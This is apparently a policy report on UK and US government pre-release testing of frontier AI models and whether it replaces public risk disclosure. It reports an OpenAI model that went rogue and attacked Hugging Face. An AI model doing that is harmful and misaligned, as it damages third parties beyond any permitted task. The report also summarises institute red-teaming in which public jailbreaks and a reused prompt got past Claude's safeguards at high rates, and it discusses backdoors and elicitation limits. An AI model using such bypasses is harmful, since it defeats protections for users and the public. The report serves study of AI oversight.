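# Pre-deployment testing by the UK and US AI safety institutes as a substitute for public disclosure

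## What are the institutes, and what would it mean for them to replace publication?

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models, sometimes before their release. The companies that build the models take part voluntarily. The British body had run its first test of an unreleased model by early 2024, and such tests have since become one of the few ways for anyone outside a company to learn what a new model does before the public starts to use it. They have also raised the question of whether a company that has told a government tester about a danger still owes the same information to everyone else.

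### What developers know, and how others find out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what existing models can do. The term is relative, so models that counted as frontier in 2024 no longer do. Examples from 2026 are Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such a model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate other programs, and criminals can use the same abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists the four areas that the institute's first published tests covered: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the model's capacity to act on its own, and the strength of its safeguards. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests.

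Developers know more about these dangers than anyone else. A developer has its model in house before release and can run it with the safeguards switched off. It has records of what the model did in training and when staff used it, and it knows which of its tests went badly and which it never ran. An independent researcher usually gets the finished product on the same day as customers, with the safeguards on. Such researchers can still find problems. The British institute's first published exercise used models already on the market and showed that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) got past the safeguards. But independent researchers start late, and they cannot examine versions that the developer keeps to itself. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed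 that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source machine-learning tools. The victim of such an attack can see the intrusion, but the company that ran the model can much more easily trace it to that model.

A developer's risk knowledge consists of test results, incidents and doubts about safeguards. The public usually learns some of it from the system card, a document the developer issues at release to report how it tested the model and what risks it found. Except where a law prescribes the contents, the developer decides what to include and in how much detail. Readers cannot easily tell a test that found nothing from one the developer left out.

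### The two institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In June of that year, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the responsible ministry, had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and says it now has over 100 technical staff.

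It has also moved within government. For most of its life it was a directorate of DSIT, and its website still describes it that way. But in July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reshuffle, assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

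The American institute started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. President Biden had called for it in an executive order, which President Trump repealed on taking office in January 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the repeal also ended a requirement that companies share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. The institute survived the repeal, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

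By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the President's new term for AI. Its leadership has been less stable than its work. The administration removed one director in April 2026 after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, reports that in November the head of NIST was also acting director of the center, and that center officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP attributed the informal reporting to two former officials who would not be named.

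Both institutes are non-statutory, so no act of the legislature sets out their functions or powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that neither federal agencies nor companies have any legal duty to listen to the American institute. Neither institute can demand a document or stop a release. The lack of a statute also helps to explain the renaming and moving, since ministers and presidents can rearrange such bodies without asking the legislature. In June 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill that would write the American institute into law.

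The UK and US institutes are in a similar legal position, but the British one has a much larger budget. The AP puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million and the British budget at almost six times as much.

The American figures differ because of a loan. Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, and the AP's figure matches this. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. The loan runs over two years, adding $5 million a year.

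The two articles probably also used different years for the British figure. DSIT's (2025) research spending plans to 2029/2030 set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each year after that. At about $1.34 to the pound, £60 million is roughly $80 million, or eight times $10 million, and £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. Neither article gives the British figure behind its ratio, so this is a reconstruction, but it reproduces both ratios without assuming that either outlet made an error. Both ratios may soon be out of date. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports, and the effect on the annual gap depends on how many years that money covers.

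Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center. Size matters because if an institute is to be the only outsider that knows about a risk, it has to be able to understand what it receives. The American center has a strong reputation for technical talent, but Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that it needed more resources and that government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in industry.

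### The substitution claim

Neither institute describes the public as its main audience. The British institute gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Since the 2025 change, the American institute's mission has been to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, contrasts this with its earlier mission of working with academia and civil society as well as industry. Both institutes have published findings, but a body whose mission is to inform ministers or deal with companies can do its job without telling the public anything.

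The substitution claim is that a developer that tells an institute about a risk need not also tell the public. The claim applies to each finding separately, so it can hold for one and fail for another from the same tests. It goes further than two ideas that people easily confuse with it. The first is that government testing is useful, which almost everyone in this debate accepts. The second is that a developer may withhold dangerous details, such as the exact wording of an attack, or delay an announcement until it has fixed a flaw. A developer can do both and still tell the public that the flaw exists and how serious it is, which the substitution claim would not require.

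To illustrate the alternatives, suppose that three weeks before a model's release, the developer's testers find that it refuses a direct request to write software for breaking into a hospital's network. When the user splits the job into small, innocent-looking steps, however, the model complies in one attempt out of five.

In the first case, the institute **replaces the public** as the recipient of the finding. The developer gives the institute the finding and the figures, but discloses in the system card only that it tested for cyber misuse with a government partner. Hospitals do not learn that they should prepare, and legislators do not learn that there is anything to ask about. The institute is the only outsider able to object, so if it misjudges the finding or the developer ignores its advice, no other outsider knows enough to step in.

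The institute might instead **add a check** to publication. Suppose the developer publishes the one-in-five figure in its system card but leaves out the wording of the requests. The institute, which also has access to the model, repeats the test with better-designed steps and gets one in three. The developer then has to correct its figure or explain the difference. If the government closed the institute, the public would still have the developer's disclosure but would lose such corrections.

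The institute could also **pass on** what it learns. The developer tells only the institute, which then publishes the result, perhaps after the developer has repaired the safeguard. The public gets the information indirectly, and only while the institute is free to publish. A government can take that freedom away. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American center from publishing its assessments, though testing continued.

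When a developer hands a finding to an institute, it has told one government body and nobody else, whether this replaces publication or the institute later passes the finding on to the public. The developer may not control what the institute does next, and may not be able to predict it. So a company could tell an institute about a risk, believing in good faith that the public would eventually hear of it, and be wrong.

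The institutes have sometimes done more than receive information. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, and none from the American center. The British institute's work was a check on the developers' own testing, and its results reached the public, although in documents that the developers wrote.

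In November 2026, the British institute's directors passed on their assessment of the growing risks of AI to the Prime Minister in a private briefing. It was published the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, only because he had asked the institute to publish it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This was valuable for the public to hear from an official tester, but in the reported passages the directors were assessing the whole field, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular product would want something more specific.

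The AP cites American car safety as a more established example of passing test results on to the public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and uses them to set national standards. Buyers can therefore find out how a car protects its driver without relying on the manufacturer's claims.

Developers rarely claim outright that institute testing can substitute for public disclosure. They give an institute access and publish a system card, but don't say how the two relate. Governments' public statements tend to go against the claim. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the 10 Downing Street press release that accompanied the letter, proposes four international guardrails, one of which is that governments and the public should both hear about the risks and that developers should be open about what they know. The claim is therefore mostly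 worth judging as a description of practice rather than as a doctrine, by asking whether some knowledge about risks in fact reaches an institute and goes no further.

That is hard to observe from outside. System cards are public, but usually only the developer and the institute know what they shared with each other. The evidence has to come from the terms of developers' access agreements, the institutes' later publications, and cases where a finding came to light that the developer had left out of its own account.

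## What have developers agreed to give the institutes?

Most of what developers have promised government testers is public only in outline, through summit statements, press releases and memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which state what two parties intend to do but are usually not legally binding. Neither the companies nor the institutes appear to have published the agreements that govern the testing itself. The public record still shows how the promises grew between 2023 and 2026, and one clause from a summit in Seoul comes close to stating the substitution claim.

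### The promises of 2023

The earliest promise is in Rishi Sunak's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). Speaking as Prime Minister on 12 June, he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Britain had no institute yet, only an expert taskforce with £100 million in funding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of the same three companies.

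Sunak's phrase was ambiguous. Early access presumably means that the government sees a model before customers do, but priority access might only mean that government testers go to the front of the queue once the model is on sale. A company could keep its word by offering either. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share.

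In November 2023 Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies held a session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records their agreement that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. In a press release, the government presented this as a move away from letting the companies alone judge whether their models are safe.

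The Bletchley statement did not commit any company to hand over a model. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies present were American, so the larger share of this work fell to the United States. The statement also preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy a model, which gave Britain a reason to test American models but no right to obtain them.

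The governments also planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely. They named public trust as a shared objective, but the statement contains no plan to publish results, so a government could comply fully while sharing its findings only with other governments.

### The Seoul clause on transparency

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies initially signed a set of voluntary commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses. Most of them concern how a company manages severe risks. It should assess the risks, set thresholds beyond which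 they would be intolerable, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold.

In Clause VII, the companies agree to be open with the public about how they implement the preceding clauses, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If they withhold information on these grounds, they "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, such as their home governments or a body that those governments appoint. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted at the time that this limited the promise of public transparency.

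A developer could use this clause to argue that informing an institute can substitute for public disclosure. If its testers found a flaw that attackers could exploit, publishing the flaw would increase risk, so the exception would apply. The developer could then inform an institute, as the second sentence recommends, and meet all the clause's requirements without telling the public.

The wording only partly supports that argument. "Insofar as" limits the exception to information that would do harm. In the hospital example, the exception would cover the wording of the requests but probably not the one-in-five figure, which would give an attacker little help in getting the same result. "More detailed" also implies that the public has received something less detailed, and elsewhere in the document the companies affirm that they will publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations.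 On the most natural reading, a company publishes what it safely can and gives governments a fuller version, which does not fully support the substitution claim.

One clause is more loosely worded, however. A company could call a bad test result commercially sensitive because it can reduce sales. The company would have to weigh its own interest against the benefit to society, and the clause gives no one else a role in that decision.

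It is also unclear how much the promise of transparency covers, even before any exception applies. Being open about "implementation" could mean publishing the results of risk assessments or describing the company's procedures. Sunak's words support the second reading. In a UK government press release, he said the companies would provide transparency and accountability "on their plans to develop safe AI". A developer that reads the clause this way can withhold findings without relying on an exception.

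The promise to governments is even weaker. The companies "will" provide public transparency, but they only "should" share the fuller information with governments, and only "as appropriate". The clause does not make telling a government a condition of withholding information from the public, so a company could invoke the exception and then decide that sharing with an institute was inappropriate too. The substitution claim only makes sense if the institute gets the information, so anyone who bases it on the Seoul commitments has to add a condition that the text lacks.

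The document defines a home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the United States, even though Google runs its AI division from London. Home governments are only one example of a trusted actor, so an American company may count the British institute as another, but it could satisfy the clause without telling that institute anything. The smaller, American institute therefore fits the clause best for most leading developers.

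Under Clause VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models' risks. Readers should therefore be able to find out whether an institute was involved. But a company can meet this commitment by naming the institute, without disclosing any of the institute's findings.

### The American memoranda of 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The central term, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, was that the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. This was firmer than Sunak's "early or priority" access, because a company could not meet it by offering only models it had already released.

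The two companies described the timing a little differently. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on "pre-release testing of our future models". FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* includes a statement from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about testing before "widespread deployment". Taken literally, Clark's phrase would allow testing to start after a company had given a model to a first group of customers, though he may not have intended that distinction. The announcement doesn't define a "major" model or set a minimum number of days before release, so there is no public term to check either man's wording against.

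The American institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes had signed their own memorandum in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they would develop tests together and exchange information and staff. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that they would share access to models. By August, FedScoop reports, the British institute had given the Americans its results from testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's June release. A developer that informs one institute should therefore expect the other to hear of it, at least while the two governments are on good terms.

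By September 2025, the AI Security Institute had written that OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. With such details, a tester can look directly for the weak point in a filter, while an outsider would have to find it by trial and error. NIST (2025) reported that both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of research and evaluations that the American institute carried out with the British institute.

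The feedback reached the developers, and the two companies told the public about it in blog posts. But those posts covered vulnerabilities the companies had acted on, so they are poor evidence of what a company would disclose about a flaw it could not fix.

### The British memoranda of 2025

Britain has published the full text of three memoranda that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed with developers in 2025. They deal mostly with economic growth and better public services, and cover testing only briefly.

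The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on 13 February, has one passage on the institute. In it, the department and Anthropic agree to continue their research collaboration through the institute to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and to work together to mitigate those risks. Anthropic described the memorandum mainly as a way to improve how people in Britain access government information and services online.

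July's agreement with OpenAI, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), is somewhat more specific. The collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute and work to spread knowledge of models' changing capabilities and risks across government. OpenAI (2025) also presented its agreement as a partnership for economic growth. Neither text contains a promise of access to an unreleased model.

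The December agreement with Google DeepMind does cover access. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It keeps the word "priority" from Sunak's speech but omits "early", so on paper the company could comply without giving the institute access to any model before release.

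In practice Google DeepMind has done more than that. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write for the company that it has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. A parliamentary question in January 2026 presupposed that the institute had tested Gemini 3 before release. The published texts are thus a poor guide to how much access the institute gets. They show only what a company has publicly agreed to, and the company can scale back anything beyond that without breaking a published promise.

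Google DeepMind and the institute also announced a separate memorandum on research. Isaac and Larter list shared access to proprietary models, data and ideas, and joint reports for the research community. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives much the same account, and names the monitoring of models' written reasoning as one of the first topics. This is the only British arrangement of 2025 whose parties have described publication as part of the deal. However, they describe joint research, and neither mentions a right for the institute to independently publish its results from testing Google models.

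The department's three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They leave any binding agreements between the parties unaffected, which allows for separate contracts on matters such as secrecy. The institute presumably has some, since a company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without rules about who may see it. If so, those contracts probably contain the terms most relevant to the claim that testing can substitute for public disclosure.

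### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the American institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the most detailed official description of American access so far. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research.

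Developers "frequently" give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to find out how much a model could help with a weapon if someone got past its safeguards. When the finished product refuses such a request, testers learn only that the refusal works. The public cannot tell whether the agreements require developers to keep providing these versions.

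The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI's national security risks. Classified testing should let evaluators draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hostile states' methods, but it probably also makes their results harder to publish.

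According to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, which it did not name. As far as outsiders could tell, the institute therefore had some information about risks that had not been made public. Keeping that information private is easy to defend while nobody outside the company can use the model. It is harder to defend if the company later releases the model and leaves the institute's findings out of the system card, or if the model can do damage from inside the company, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face.

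NIST said the information-sharing was meant to support voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding "in government" of what AI can do and the state of international competition. In 2024, it had spoken of safe and trustworthy AI. The new wording fits the narrower mission that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the center in 2025.

NIST announced that the center had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Nobody has disclosed which terms changed. The 2024 description of access to major new models may still hold, but it describes agreements that the parties have since replaced.

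Microsoft signed with the British institute too. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the two agreements together as joint work to test its frontier models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* emphasizes better methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also mentions research into how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

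The American announcement disappeared from the government's website within a week. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on 11 May that the link led to an error message and later redirected to the center's own site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the center's staff were told to take the page down but were given no reason.

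The best available explanation is in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). A single unnamed source told Axios that the instruction came while the White House was working out its executive order on AI, and the timing fits. There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed. The government had withdrawn its public account of the terms, but stored copies of the announcement describing them survive.

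### What is still unknown

The table lists the terms of the main agreements. In the British column, "none" means the published text has no such term. In the American columns, "unknown" means the term may exist in an unpublished text.

| Term | US memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | UK memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 |
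|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after release; notice period unknown | None | Before and after release; notice period unknown |
| Depth of access | "Major new models"; details unknown | "Priority technical access" (Google DeepMind only) | Evaluation and research; details unknown |
| Versions without safeguards | Unknown | None | Frequent in practice; any duty unknown |
| Classified testing | Unknown | None | Yes |
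| Feedback to the developer | Yes, with the UK institute | General promises to work together on risks | Yes, for voluntary improvements |
| Confidentiality | Unknown | Data protection law only (Google DeepMind) | Unknown |
| Institute's right to publish | Unknown | None | Unknown |

None of the American agreements from 2024 or 2026 appears to be public in full. Anyone can request federal records under the US Freedom of Information Act, but no copy of the memoranda seems to have been released that way. The British institute's testing agreements and its research memorandum with Google DeepMind also don't appear to be public in full.

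The only public figure for how early developers would give access comes from outside these agreements. Axios reports that the executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to give the government voluntary access up to 30 days before release, but under a framework that other agencies are to design. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave access two days before release would be within the limit.

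Confidentiality covers at least which companies have given access. In January 2026 the British government was asked in Parliament whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied as the responsible minister that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". The Seoul clause lets companies withhold information from the public on essentially the same two grounds, and here the government applied them even to whether a test had taken place.

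When neither the company nor the institute mentions a test, the policy makes it hard to tell whether the institute tested the model in confidence or the company refused. Outsiders then depend on leaks and press reports, such as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The most important gap is that nothing the parties have released shows whether the institute can publish its results without the developer's consent. Narayan added that the institute aims to publish results where these sensitivities allow, but that aim does not give it a right it could enforce against a developer. If the unpublished agreements give developers a veto, the public learns from the institute only what the developer allows. If the institute is free to publish, a developer risks publication each time it shares an unflattering result, and telling the institute comes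 much closer to telling the public.

Even a firm right to publish would bind only the developer, so it would not have protected the American center from the reported order to stop publishing. In June, US Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported order (Budd, 2026).

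## How does a test run from access to publication?

The most detailed public record of a test dates from late 2024, when the two institutes examined an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published a long technical report on each. The reports use the institutes' names at the time, US AISI and UK AISI. Both models are now outdated. Epoch AI's *o1*, an entry in a database that ranks models by overall capability, lists OpenAI's model as first of 86 at its release and 117th of 240 by June 2026. But the reports are still the best source on what government testers do with their access and how much they can conclude from it.

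### The stages of a test

Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Staff from both institutes had tested the model during "a limited period of pre-deployment access", according to the public summary of the test, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The summary of the other test, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses almost the same phrase. Neither summary gives a number of days, so the public cannot tell how long the testers had access.

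The institutes ran separate tests and compared their methods and findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), a trade-press item, described the Claude exercise as parallel testing and noted that the institutes had not shared such results before.

According to US AISI and UK AISI's full report on Claude, staff first tried out their tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and the surrounding software, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and drafted their findings. When they tested o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had to do the full run twice because some faults remained after the first round of corrections.

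In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal instead of answering a single question. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what had happened so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and included the result in the next message. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. The American hacking tests allowed 100 messages per attempt.

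The corrections matter because a model can fail a task it is able to solve. In some of the British hacking tests, Claude found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. The testers found these cases by hand and counted them as correct. With less time, they might have recorded them as failures.

For o1, the American institute also had help from specialists elsewhere in government, whom few independent researchers could call on. Those from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

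Both developers received findings before they released their models, but the institutes published their reports only afterwards. The Claude report came out on 19 November, 28 days after the release. When OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, it disclosed in its system card that the institutes had tested a version of the model but left out their results. The institutes published their report 13 days later, on 18 December. Until then, anyone who relied on the card knew that a government test had taken place but didn't know the results. The hospitals in the earlier example were permanently in that position.

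Neither delay was long, but a report published after the release cannot help the public judge whether the release should go ahead.

### What the institutes found

The institutes tested the upgraded Claude in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They tested o1 in only the first three. To put the scores in context, they ran the same tests on models that were already on sale. They compared Claude with its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude, though they did not run every test on every model.

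| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
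| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the three hacking rows, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A technical non-expert is someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience. In the machine-learning row, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the best result a human had achieved.

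Most of the scores were close to those of models that people could already use. The main exception was o1's result on the American hacking challenges, where it solved three cryptography problems that every other model had failed to solve.

Some of the differences may be noise. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in its own test, but 46% a month later, when it served as a comparison model for o1. The British institute counted 14 such tasks in the first report and 13 in the second, so solving six tasks instead of five would account for the whole rise. The o1 report also gives two different scores for o1 on these tasks, 36% in the detailed results, as in the table, and 46% in the opening summary, so it is unclear whether o1 did worse than Claude or matched it.

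For both models, the public got only the American institute's biology results. The British institute also tested biology, but stated in each report that it was not publishing those findings "at this time" and gave no reason. This is a documented case of an institute holding unpublished test results on a released model, although the public knows they exist.

The American biology tests consisted of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Claude did worse than human experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on data tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. The testers assessed only practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished British tests covered that subject.

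The least reassuring results concerned Claude's safeguards. The American testers got past them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. The British testers reused a prompt they had developed against the previous Claude, without changing it. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied with 78% at the first attempt and 98% within five. On a private set about criminal activity, which the institute had written in consultation with the Home Office, the figures were 72% and 85%. A simple template also raised the share of harmful multi-step tasks that Claude agreed to carry out from 13% to 84%.

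The British institute concluded that Anthropic's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. It said this was consistent with earlier research on other models.

US AISI and UK AISI published these success rates without the prompts, and the British attacks appear under names such as "Known Attack #1". The developer in the hospital example could publish its one-in-five figure in the same way.

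### Why a reassuring result is weak evidence

When testers break a safeguard, they show that it can be broken, at least in the version they tested. A failed task is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. Bringing out an ability, which evaluators call elicitation, takes time, money and a model that works properly, all of which the institutes were short of in 2024.

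US AISI and UK AISI had limited time to test Claude, so they expected real users to find further ways to improve its performance and get around its safeguards. A later review, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), supports this expectation. It found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat those that went wrong.

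Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Nobody has published how long access lasted in 2024, so it is impossible to say whether that was an improvement.

Longer access can also delay a release, and if testers start early, the developer may change the model so much before release that their results no longer apply to the product.

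The o1 test shows how testing an unfinished model can affect the results. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version with better tool use might score higher on many tests. On one group of tasks that required noticing a faulty tool, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. The newer model may have been worse at this, or the test version's defects may have lowered its score.

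That version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release, which may be why the institutes did not test o1's safeguards. Users therefore could not learn from the published test how well the finished product would refuse harmful requests.

Both institutes also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person for the same work, and they acknowledged that this could understate the models' abilities. In the American biology test, o1 appeared weaker than human experts when it answered each cloning question once, but it matched them when the testers let it answer 20 times and took its most frequent answer. The testers did not try this method on the questions about DNA and protein sequences because there were 600 of those, compared with 33 about cloning, and it would have cost too much.

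The British hacking tests also had few difficult tasks. Only two of the tasks used for o1 required a security expert's skills, and none required a state hacker's. The British institute wrote that, given the constraints, it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. That limit is what a government would most want to know before a release.

### How deep the access needs to go

More time would help less if testers could still only send a model messages and read its replies. Evaluators call this black-box access, and the tests in the 2024 reports need nothing more. Charnock and colleagues describe two deeper kinds. With grey-box access, evaluators can see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and can train it further on their own data. With white-box access, they can fully examine and alter its internal processing.

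Each step makes a negative result more convincing. If testers train a model on examples of a dangerous task and it still fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability than if they had only asked it to do the task. According to Charnock and colleagues, black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). White-box attacks can reveal dangerous abilities that black-box tests miss.

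By 2026, developers had given the American center versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Under this classification, that still counts as black-box access, because the testers judge the models by their replies.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, made a similar case in its comments on draft European rules, arguing that evaluators cannot identify some of the most serious risks through a remote interface alone. The draft covered access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to everything the developer's employees can use.

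Developers reasonably object that someone with deep access could steal the model, work out how the company built it, or leak a method for defeating its filters. Charnock and colleagues take this seriously but think companies can manage most of the risk, for example by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Neither arrangement requires giving a government a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues also concede that some of the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for large models.

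### What the developer knows besides

Even an excellent test covers only part of what a developer knows about risks. The table compares what the testers could observe in 2024, as far as the two reports show, with what a developer might know. The last column is based partly on researchers' proposals for what developers should share.

| Subject | What the testers could observe | What the developer may also know |
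|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Performance on chosen tasks | Results of its own tests, including conflicting ones |
| Training | Nothing directly | How much dangerous material the model learned from |
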